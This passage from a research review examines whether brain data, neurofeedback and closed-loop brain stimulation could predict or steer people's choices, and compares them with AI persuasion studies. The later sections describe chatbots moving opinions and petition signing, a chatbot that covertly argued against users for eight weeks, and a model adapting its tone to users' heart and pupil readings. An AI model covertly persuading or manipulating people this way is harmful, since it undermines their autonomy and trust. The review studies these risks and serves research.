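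Volunteers watched shapes wobble on a screen and had to "generate a mental state" that would reduce the wobble, without being told how, according to the University of Rochester's *Sculpting the brain (without chisel or scalpel)* (2024). Each shape steadied when the volunteer's brain activity moved towards the pattern the researchers had assigned to that shape's group. NR Times' *Scientists develop method to ‘sculpt’ brain activity* reports that training took six daily sessions, with cash bonuses.

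Afterwards, the volunteers distinguished shapes more sharply across the hidden boundary than across control boundaries, though they were unaware of having learned any categories. AZoLifeSciences' *Molding the Mind* (2024) reported that people whose brain patterns changed more also tended to show larger changes in perception. This makes it less likely that the result came just from looking at the shapes for hours.

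A related experiment made two familiar objects harder to tell apart. Peng, Wammes and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback*, showed 20 people a wobbling piece of furniture, such as a bed. The wobble shrank when their brain activity also showed signs of a different piece, such as a chair. As people improved, the software required stronger signs of the second piece. The volunteers knew that the feedback depended on their performance but not that it was linked to a second piece of furniture.

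After three training sessions, people were worse at distinguishing the bed from the chair, compared with a pair of objects they had not trained on. The two objects' activity patterns in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also became harder to distinguish. No group received sham feedback. Each volunteer also saw the wobbling bed, but not the untrained pair, in 30 training runs, so familiarity could account for part of the difference.

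The procedure, which made a bed look slightly more like a chair, took five scanning sessions of an hour and a half each. At an estimated $935 an hour for a 3-tesla scanner, the scanning cost about $7,000 per person. Eight other people started the study but did not finish all five sessions.

### Attention, music and treatment

Some feedback loops adapt a task to the person's brain activity. *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research* describes an experiment by deBettencourt and colleagues in which people in a scanner responded to pictures of faces and scenes. When a decoder detected that their attention was slipping, the task became harder. Afterwards, they had fewer lapses of attention. A game or an app could use the same principle to keep someone watching, if a headset could track attention well enough.

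Music is another candidate, because software can change it continuously without interrupting the listener. *Music in the loop*, a review of neurofeedback that uses music, found no agreement on how to measure success. It also cites an earlier review of 11 neurofeedback studies, in which the share of participants who did not respond to the training ranged from 16% to 57% and averaged 38%. A service that relies on this kind of learning might therefore fail with more than a third of its users.

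Treatment trials give a better idea of how well neurofeedback works against a proper control. The results are mostly disappointing:

- For post-traumatic stress disorder, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* combined eight trials with 248 people. EEG neurofeedback had a moderate benefit over passive controls, but the comparison with active controls was inconclusive. So was the comparison of fMRI neurofeedback with active controls.
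- For depression, the pilot trial *Self-blame in major depression* found fMRI neurofeedback no better than psychological strategies that patients practised by themselves.
- For muscle pain, the EEG trial *Neurofeedback for Management of Musculoskeletal Pain* found that training did not significantly change the brain rhythm it targeted. The treatment and control groups followed similar trends.

Active controls matter because patients who spend hours with impressive equipment and attentive staff may feel better whatever the feedback contains. Testing an influence campaign would require the same kind of control. If people who play a headset game buy more of the sponsor's shoes, the cause could be the sponsor's logo or the fun of playing. The sponsor would have to give another group of players random feedback to find out whether the brain signals had helped.

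## Closed-loop electrical, magnetic and ultrasound stimulation

A stimulator changes brain activity without showing the person anything. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), the most established kind, sends electrical pulses through thin electrodes that surgeons place deep in the brain. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that patients have received at least 300,000 DBS devices. Most of these deliver the same pulses all day. A closed-loop device instead adjusts its pulses to the brain activity it records.

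### How the loop works

The implant records the electrical activity around an electrode and measures the strength of one rhythm, the biomarker. It compares that strength with a threshold, then raises, lowers or maintains the current and repeats the process.

For Parkinson's disease, the usual biomarker is the beta rhythm, at 13 to 30 cycles per second. It strengthens when patients are slow and stiff, and weakens when medication or stimulation helps them. The simplest controller has one threshold, $\theta$:

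$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{high}} & \text{if } \beta > \theta \\ A_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the rhythm and $A$ is the amplitude of the pulses. According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, such a controller checks the signal every 100 milliseconds. It usually waits 200 to 500 milliseconds after a crossing, then changes the amplitude over about 250.

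A dual-threshold controller works more slowly, over minutes. It raises the amplitude in small steps while beta is above an upper threshold, lowers it while beta is below a lower one, and otherwise keeps it the same. The doctor sets limits that the amplitude cannot pass.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives typical threshold settings. A single threshold is halfway between a patient's baseline and peak beta signal, and dual thresholds are a fifth of the way in from each end of that range. If the signal runs from 10 to 20 units, the single threshold is 15 and the dual thresholds are 12 and 18.

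Neither rule involves machine learning. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* calls reinforcement learning and a related search method the dominant approach to adaptive stimulation, but Koeglsperger and colleagues say current controllers typically use one or two thresholds. More elaborate AI is still at the research stage or works outside the loop. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* studied recordings from four patients, aiming towards stimulators that tune themselves. The implant maker NeuroPace has a neural network that sorts brain recordings for doctors to review, but the network does not set the pulses.

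A threshold controller can suppress a single brain rhythm. It does not track what the person is looking at or deciding, so it could not steer them towards a product or a candidate without additional software.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Doctors have been able to prescribe beta-controlled stimulation since January 2025. The largest test so far is ADAPT-PD, a trial that enrolled 68 patients who already had DBS implants. Compared with continuous stimulation, dual-threshold stimulation gave them on average about 1.4 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. Results varied widely, with 22 patients doing better and 13 worse. With a single threshold, 13 did better and 16 worse.

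The comparison with continuous stimulation was not blinded, so patients' expectations may have contributed to the gain. The analysis left out about a third of those enrolled, because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. The average gain is also close to the smallest that patients would notice, whereas getting a DBS implant in the first place typically adds 3 to 5 hours (Koeglsperger et al.).

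About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them less time with good movement than continuous stimulation did. They may have valued steadier symptoms or a feeling of control, which the movement diaries did not capture. But a company that tuned its stimulators to users' preferences could not assume this would also treat the disease better.

In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients reported better overall well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it. They also knew which mode they were on. Fleeting and colleagues report that setting up the device took an average of seven sessions.

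The beta rhythm would be a poor guide for anyone who wanted to influence mood, because its relationship with mood is weak and inconsistent. Even for movement symptoms, differences in beta explain only about 17% to 20% of the differences between patients, although beta may track changes within one patient better. Heartbeats and body movements can also contaminate the recording and trigger stimulation by mistake.

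### Depression implants

Depression has no biomarker like the beta rhythm that works for most patients, so researchers have looked for a separate one in each person. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati et al., 2021) describes this approach in a 36-year-old woman whom several drug combinations and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped.

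Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain. Over ten days, she rated her symptoms hundreds of times while the researchers recorded her brain activity and tried stimulating different sites. Fast activity in the amygdala distinguished her worse periods from her better ones with 77% accuracy. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

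She then received a permanent implant with one lead in each area. Whenever the amygdala signal crossed a threshold, the device stimulated the reward region for six seconds. It detected the signal about 468 times a day, but the researchers capped treatment at 300 bursts, or 30 minutes, a day.

The patient's score on a standard 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. On a shorter scale, her score fell from 12 to 1 by the morning after treatment began. The clinicians who rated her usually, but not always, did not know the stimulation settings. The study had only one patient and no sham period, so it could not establish how much of her recovery came from the stimulation.

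She had agreed to the treatment and knew its purpose, but the 1-milliamp bursts were too weak to feel, so she could not have told by feel when the device was acting on her mood. A device that influenced someone's mood this way for a sponsor's benefit would exactly fit the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

Earlier trials of continuous stimulation give reason for caution. Neither of the two largest sham-controlled trials found a significant benefit, according to a summary by Krystal, Chang and colleagues in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. The research group behind the single-patient study is now running a trial of personalised implants. Its final stage, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, is a blinded crossover that compares closed-loop bursts with bursts on a fixed schedule, which can show whether responding to the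 biomarker adds any benefit.

A team at Zhejiang University in China announced stronger results in November 2026. All six patients with its DeepAxtiv implant responded, with first effects after one to eight weeks, and five reached remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and the team has not published a paper. One patient's symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on, but there was no report of blinding. Even if expectation effects played no part, five remissions in six patients are statistically compatible with a true remission rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

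| Treatment | Patients | Response with stimulation | Response with sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, ventral capsule (Krystal and colleagues) | 29 | 20% | 14% |
| Continuous, subcallosal cingulate (Krystal and colleagues) | 90 | 20% | 17% |
| Personalised closed loop (Scangos and colleagues) | 1 | The patient responded | Not tested |
| DeepAxtiv (Inside BCI) | 6 | 100% | Not tested |

Studies of closed-loop implants for other psychiatric conditions are just as small. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five published between 2021 and 2024, with one to five participants each. They covered depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating.

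### Changing a gamble

The most direct evidence that stimulation can change a choice comes from card games. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, 15 people gambled on cards while researchers briefly stimulated the right subthalamic nucleus, a common DBS target. Stimulation made them take fewer risks (Cohen's d of 0.72, a medium-to-large effect). It also strengthened theta, a slower rhythm than beta, in the same area.

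The researchers then set the device to give one second of stimulation whenever theta rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. Fleeting and colleagues report that nine patients who played with this loop running were more risk-averse than without stimulation. A different team, Patel, Herrington and colleagues, had already found that intermittent stimulation of the same nucleus made people more risk-averse, in *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* (2018).

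This loop changed choices, the fourth link in the chain, without using an image or an argument. But it shifted people's general caution during a game and did not make anyone favour a particular card. Comparing the stimulation with no stimulation doesn't show that the theta trigger mattered, because bursts at random moments might have worked as well. The direction of the effect may depend on the exact site, since the study of 15 people linked stimulation-induced risk-seeking to the lower part of the nucleus.

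### Choosing where to stimulate with a model

The targets for all these implants were found through anatomy or trial and error. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues instead used a simulated visual cortex to choose where to stimulate. They trained image-recognition networks whose units lie on a flat sheet, with units that respond similarly close together, as in the brain. Two macaques each had electrode arrays in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. The researchers matched each electrode to a point on the sheet by comparing recorded and simulated responses to 4,000 images.

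They could then simulate the effect of a current. At a distance $d$ from the electrode, the model changes a unit's activity by

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\; r_{\text{max}})\; e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

Here $f$ is the pulse frequency, $\gamma$ converts frequency into firing rate, and $r_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline of 30 spikes a second. To prevent unrealistic activity, $r_{\text{max}}$ caps the rate at 200 spikes a second. The distance $\lambda$ grows with the current $I$, so a stronger current affects a wider area. When $d$ equals $\lambda$, the effect is 37% of its value at the electrode.

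For each site, the researchers generated a series of seven images that changed gradually in a way the site's neurons were sensitive to. A monkey saw one image for a fifth of a second, then chose whether it looked more like the first or the last image in the series. On half the trials, the researchers passed a current of 50 microamps through one electrode. The model predicted how far the current would shift the monkey's choices, and the researchers tested the combinations of site and images with the largest predicted shifts.

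| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured shifts | 0.53 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Overall shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

The first experiment suggests that the model could rank the combinations, since a correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variance in the shifts. The second suggests that stimulation could push choices in a planned direction, with an effect size of 0.67, but neither experiment showed both. The second monkey was not in the later experiment because its implant's signal had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues also had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and images, so the model's contribution is uncertain.

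The same paper describes an epilepsy patient, studied by Gerwin Schalk and colleagues in 2017, who saw illusory faces on whatever he was looking at when current passed through electrodes over a face-selective area. The effect was vivid enough for him to notice and describe, which makes it a poor tool for covert influence.

### Behaviour triggered by light in mice

An electrode activates every neuron near it, but researchers can use light to activate individual cells. They first alter a mouse's neurons genetically so that the neurons respond to light and glow when active. They then find the cells that fire during a learned task and use a hologram to split a laser beam into spots that land only on those cells.

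*Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* describes two ways to choose which neurons to activate. One uses a statistical map of which neurons tend to fire together to find those that can activate the rest of the group. The other selects neurons by their average activity during the task. Activating the right neurons improved the animals' performance and sometimes produced the trained behaviour with no stimulus on the screen. Activating 10 to 30 neurons at once could be enough to make others fire.

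In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice learned to report artificial activation of their neurons, which does not require perceiving a normal image. They may simply have detected that something unusual had happened in their brains. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* provides better evidence of a visual signal. Researchers activated neurons that respond most strongly to the same line orientation, and a decoder trained only on responses to real lines could classify the resulting activity when no image was shown.

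These experiments show that a small, well-chosen stimulation pattern can trigger an action. They depended on weeks of training, because the pattern triggered a response the animal had already learned. Applying the method to a person would require genetically altered neurons and optical access to the brain, and nobody knows which cells in a human brain would correspond to a preference for one brand.

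### Stimulation from outside the head

Devices that need no surgery could reach far more people, but their effects are weaker or less precise. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil against the scalp to induce a current in the cortex beneath it. Transcranial electrical stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, but the skin and skull divert much of it. Focused ultrasound sends sound waves through the skull and can reach small, deep targets such as the amygdala.

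Closed-loop TMS can use an EEG cap to time each pulse to a brain rhythm. In 2018, Christoph Zrenner and colleagues timed repeated pulses over the motor cortex to either the trough or the peak of a rhythm there. Pulses at the trough left the area more excitable, as measured by the size of a twitch in a hand muscle, while pulses at the peak did not. But in 2019, Kristoffer Madsen and colleagues found that the response to single pulses did not depend on their timing within the rhythm. Researchers still disagree about whether timing affects a hand twitch, so they are a long way from timing pulses to change an opinion.

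Trials of electrical stimulation for mood also conflict, and their devices ran fixed programmes rather than closed loops. Rachel Woodham and colleagues tested a headset from the Swedish company Flow Neuroscience in a home trial of 174 depressed patients, published in 2024. Depression scores fell by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 with sham. The same year, Lucas Borrione and colleagues reported a home trial of a different device in 210 patients and found no advantage over sham.

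The evidence on reward is newer. Pierre Vassiliadis and colleagues reported in 2024 that overlapping electric fields aimed at the striatum, a deep brain area involved in reward, stopped feedback from helping people learn a movement. Joseph Sanguinetti and colleagues reported in 2020 that people's mood improved after ultrasound stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex, and Siti Yaakub and colleagues reported in 2025 that sensitivity to reward changed after ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens. These were small laboratory studies of short-lived effects, and they need independent replication.

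Flow already sells its headset for home use, and two American start-ups, Nudge and the OpenAI-backed Merge Labs, are developing ultrasound interfaces. Ultrasound would matter most for influence because it could reach reward and emotion areas without surgery. But it must be aimed through the skull, whose shape and thickness vary between people, so a headset that works for one user may miss the target in another.

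### Changes in personality and impulse control

Patients with brain implants sometimes have unintended changes in mood and behavior. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six people with Parkinson's disease whose compulsive gambling stopped after subthalamic stimulation. Two of them then developed mania that made the gambling worse, three had temporary relapses during depression, and apathy increased over time. In other case reports, gambling began or worsened after stimulation.

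It is hard to tell how much of this the stimulation caused. Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine can cause compulsive gambling, and doctors often reduce the dose after surgery. When a patient stops gambling, the lower dose may be the reason. When gambling began despite a lower dose, stimulation is the more likely cause, but individual case reports cannot show how often this happens.

Personality changes can also be welcome. Fleeting and colleagues summarise a study in which people with Parkinson's disease said that DBS had restored characteristics they valued in themselves. Standard outcome measures did not capture these changes.

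The same stimulation can have opposite effects in different people. When electrodes connected to a memory circuit, patients under 65 tended to decline cognitively, while older patients tended to improve. Preliminary results for a depression circuit are similar, with improvement in severely depressed patients but depression in people who had none before. Using one setting to lift a whole population's mood would probably make some people feel worse.

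### Implant security and misuse at scale

Many implants communicate wirelessly and accept software updates. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that an intruder could steal recordings or alter the stimulation, a risk researchers call "brainjacking". The essay proposes that implants decode signals on the device and send out only simple commands, so that a compromised connection reveals less. It also recommends fixed limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width, with a clinical review if the controller's output would exceed them.

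Such limits would protect against injury better than against manipulation. The woman with the depression implant improved at 1 milliamp and could not feel the stimulation, so a harmful programme could stay within limits that a doctor had approved. Detecting such a programme would require a secure record of when and why the device stimulated, one that even the manufacturer, which writes the updates, could not change.

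Physical access is the main barrier to manipulating people through implants on a large scale. There is roughly one DBS device for every 27,000 people alive, or 300,000 in total, and many of these devices cannot sense brain activity. Implants are also hard to calibrate. Calibrating the depression implant took ten days of recording inside the brain, and adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease takes repeated clinic visits and still does not suit many patients. An attacker who gained access to a thousand people's implants would therefore not have one programme that influenced them all in the same way.

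Consent protects people less well. A patient who accepts an implant to treat depression may have little choice about later updates or a new owner's terms, because switching the device off could bring the illness back. Users of home headsets can take them off whenever they like, but nobody supervises their use, and a company could change the stimulation programme for every customer overnight. The company could also measure the result through purchases or time spent in an app.

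## Whether brain data improves the prediction and change of choices

The last step is to connect a brain response to what someone believes, buys or votes for. AI-written text already changes opinions and actions, and researchers have measured its effects in tens of thousands of people. Brain data has to improve on those results and on what can be done with clicks and ratings.

### What persuasive text already achieves

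In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and evidence.

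*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether language models or people were more persuasive overall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with champion debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In text conversations, the models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so its advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver.

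Text can also change what people do. In the same project, people who talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while professional fundraisers raised 7 pence more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another.

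In the petition experiments, the models and strategies that changed opinions most also did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A brain measure that tracks agreement with a message might therefore predict poorly whether people will act on it.

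All these experiments paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

| Experiment | Influence | Outcome | Effect |
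|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One open conversation | Political opinion | Up to 11.8 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One open conversation | Political opinion | 13.9 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One open conversation | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One open conversation | Signing a petition | 13 to 20 percentage points |
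| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | Opinion on basic income | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert argument | Opinion on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations |

The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of its users. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. A video feed would be able to show clips on the topic at any time, because it chooses every clip, but a clip cannot answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

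The models' effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

### Personal data and bodily signals

Personalisation is a useful comparison for brain data, because both are supposed to make a message fit its target. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were talking to, such as the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Some methods also used age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites work from 2024 in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly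 more persuasive than generic ones.

Brain data might help more than demographic facts because it changes from moment to moment. The closest test used heart rate and pupil size instead of brain recordings. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received the headset's readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

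In conversations with the readings, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale than in those without (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point in that direction in 53% of conversations with the readings and 26% of those without. The effect looks much larger than the usual benefit of personalisation, but the estimate is very uncertain.

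It is also unclear how much the readings contributed, because Wei and colleagues switched the readings and the instructions on and off together. The chatbot asked fewer questions when both were on, and this more assertive style might have been persuasive regardless of the person's heart activity. A better control would keep the instructions but give the model someone else's readings. If the person's own readings still worked better, a company could collect them with a watch, without an EEG headset.

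### Forecasting a market from a few brains

In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a small group of people and use their average brain activity to predict what a much larger, unscanned group will choose. Most studies use fMRI because it can record from the nucleus accumbens and other deep reward areas.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, give a reason why this might work better than asking the same people what they prefer. They split the value $U$ that person $i$ places on option $o$ into two parts:

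$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

Here $V_{ao}$ is an immediate emotional response that most people share, and $V_{io}$ reflects an individual's circumstances and memories. A choice depends on both. If activity in the nucleus accumbens mostly follows the shared part, it could predict the market better than the choices of a few unusual volunteers do.

The researchers tested this using scans of 37 people who had decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 40 who had decided whether to watch videos. They also collected online choices about the same projects from 2,956 people and about the same videos from 992. The table gives the share of variance in the online choices that each model explained. Judging from the reported statistics, the tests covered 36 projects and 32 videos.

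| Predictor | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned volunteers' choices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Their brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

Brain activity clearly predicted the market better than the same people's choices did. Nucleus accumbens activity still predicted the market when the online sample differed from the volunteers in age, income and similar characteristics, while the volunteers' choices became less useful. This activity also varied less between people than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps combine an immediate reaction with other considerations. Samples of 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough to make these predictions.

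These percentages are somewhat too high, because the researchers tested the models on the same projects and videos they had used to fit them, and adding predictors always improves that fit. A standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the combined figures to about 25% and 14%. After the same correction, the volunteers' choices alone explain about 7% for crowdfunding and nothing for videos. Brain activity still adds a good deal, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few projects and videos.

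The result fits earlier work by some of the same researchers. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) also found that brain activity could forecast crowdfunding outcomes when the volunteers' own choices could not. It cites other studies in which activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast song downloads two years later and adverts' effect on sales. Researchers have since applied the approach to a restaurant chain, in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, and to share prices, in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*.

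### Persuasive messages in the scanner

The largest analysis of persuasive messages, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), pooled raw data from 16 fMRI studies with 572 participants and 739 messages. Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan and their colleagues compared brain activity with the participants' ratings and with outcomes in larger groups, such as clicks, donations and video views. Activity related to reward and to thinking about other people was higher for messages that worked better. This activity also added information about the outcomes in larger groups beyond what the participants' ratings provided.

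The effect was small. In an interview for *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers put it at a Cohen's d of 0.22 at the population level, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.11, or a little over 1% of the variance. They also said that effects varied between kinds of message, so brain data could be more useful in some campaigns than in others.

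For *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success*, O'Donnell, Tompson and colleagues scanned 50 smokers and compared their brain responses with the results of an anti-smoking campaign of 400,000 emails. Brain activity related to thinking about oneself, combined with the smokers' ratings, explained up to 65% of the variance in how well the messages did. The brain measure was useful for strong negative messages about smoking but not for neutral images. The 65% figure is much higher than the pooled estimate, but a single campaign can give an unusually good result by chance, so the pooled estimate is a better guide to what to expect from a new campaign.

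A strong brain response can also predict that a message will be less effective. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* reports that in another anti-smoking campaign, the banners that produced brain patterns most like signatures of negative emotion and vividness had lower click-through rates. A designer who optimised the banners for a fear signature, assuming that frightening banners work better, might have made the campaign worse.

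The studies also disagree on which brain area to target. Genevsky and colleagues found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict individual choices but not market outcomes, while the pooled analysis linked a network that includes this area to success in large groups. In that analysis, brain activity related to emotion tracked success with large audiences but not with the people in the scanner, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*. Such a measure might help an advertiser choose one video for everyone, but it would not help match different videos to individual viewers.

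Some studies measure commercial outcomes closer to what a video service wants, such as whether people like an advert. *Neural signals of video advertisement liking* (2023) combined fMRI recordings from 113 people who watched 85 adverts. Activity related to emotion and memory, from just after the first three seconds of an advert, predicted how much people said they liked it. However, people who like an advert may not buy the product. A video service can also get an early measure of interest without a scanner by recording when people skip an advert.

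*Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation* reports that EEG scores from laboratory viewers explained over 60% of the variance in television audiences and Twitter activity across segments of programmes. But the analysis used stepwise regression, which picks the predictors that fit best and so tends to overstate how well they will work on new programmes. Audiences and brain signals may also both change steadily during a programme, which could make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

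### Choosing a message and making a better one

All of this evidence is correlational. A message that activates a reward area may sell well because it offers a good product, and changing the message to raise that activity further might not increase sales. To find out, researchers would have to use brain data to redesign a message, show the old and new versions to randomly assigned groups, and compare what people did. No published experiment appears to have done this. The pooled analysis describes designing messages to activate these brain systems as a major goal for future work.

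Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have run this kind of experiment with behavioural data. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. The gain was about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

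A brain-based score could replace the reward model in the same procedure. Suppose someone scores 12 candidate messages and picks the one with the highest score. Under the same assumptions as for the video clips, that score will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the pooled analysis's rough correlation of 0.11, the expected real gain is about 0.18 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, which is about the uncorrected figure for brain activity and the crowdfunding projects, the expected gain is 0.8 standard deviations.

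If the messages' real effects had a standard deviation of two percentage points (a figure invented for illustration), these gains would be about 0.4 and 1.6 points. The larger gain would be worthwhile for a large campaign, but achieving it would require recording volunteers' responses to all 12 messages, whereas the reward model scores new text automatically.

### Brain scans against clicks

Most neuroforecasting studies compare brain activity with the ratings or choices of the people in the scanner. This is a fair test of which measure is more informative per person, but a video service is not limited to a sample of 40 people. It can show a new clip to a thousand users and count how many watch to the end.

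The advantage of a larger sample can be calculated. If the test viewers are a random sample of the audience, the share of variance in the clips' true completion rates that the test explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who see each clip, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in individual viewing that comes from differences between clips. Suppose $\rho$ is only 2%, because viewers' tastes and moods matter much more than the clip.

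| Test viewers per clip | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 40 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

With a thousand viewers, brain data could explain at most another 5% of the variance, however good the scans were. Scanning 25 people for an hour each would cost about $23,000 before paying staff or volunteers, while showing a clip to another thousand users costs the service almost nothing.

In the study by Genevsky and colleagues, the scanned volunteers' choices predicted the online market much less well than the first row suggests, probably in part because the volunteers were not a random sample of that market. Brain activity partly made up for this, but a platform can avoid the problem by testing clips on its own users.

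The case for using clicks is weaker when a company wants something other than clicks. People may click on a shocking headline and then think less of the brand, or watch a video to the end without buying anything. A company that also has sales records can train its model on those. Brain data would be more useful to a company that has no sales records, or that needs a forecast before it can show the product to anyone.

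### Three arguments for brain data

Supporters argue that an encoding model avoids the cost of scanning. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* proposes tools for neuromarketing, the use of brain measures in advertising. These tools would optimise stimuli against predicted brain responses before a company pays for studies with real people. TRIBE v2, the model of d'Ascoli and colleagues, makes such predictions from a video file, with a correlation close to 0.4 in its best test. But a prediction computed from a video can only contain information about viewers that is already in the video or the training data.

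Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether these predictions track behaviour. They ran the released model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared the overall strength of its predicted response with the moments viewers replayed most. After they controlled for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, not significantly different from zero. Soundtrack loudness did about as well, at 0.04. The predicted response did not track views or likes either.

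A more flexible analysis reached a correlation of 0.47, but Sahu and Pandey found that it had learned only the typical pattern of replays over a video, such as people returning to the opening. Its predictions for one video fitted other videos just as well.

All the videos were already popular, so the test could not compare hits with failures. It also used predictions only for the cortex and left out the nucleus accumbens, where the neuroforecasting evidence is strongest. Adding that area might help, but encoding models predict deep brain structures less accurately than the cortex.

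The results are better for memory. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, used TRIBE v2 to predict which short clips people would remember. For comparison, Rodrigues also used features from V-JEPA 2, the video model that supplies TRIBE v2's visual input and was not trained on brain data. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the model ranked the clips perfectly.

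| Dataset | Clips | Predicted brain response | Video features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The brain predictions did better than the comparison method on one dataset but worse on Memento10k, where Rodrigues had predicted they would do better. Combining the two methods on Memento10k raised the score slightly, from 0.594 to 0.609, so the brain training had added a little useful information. Recent systems built on image and text features score roughly 0.67 to 0.74 on this kind of task, although not on the same selection of clips. Someone who wanted a memorable advert would therefore probably start with one of those systems.

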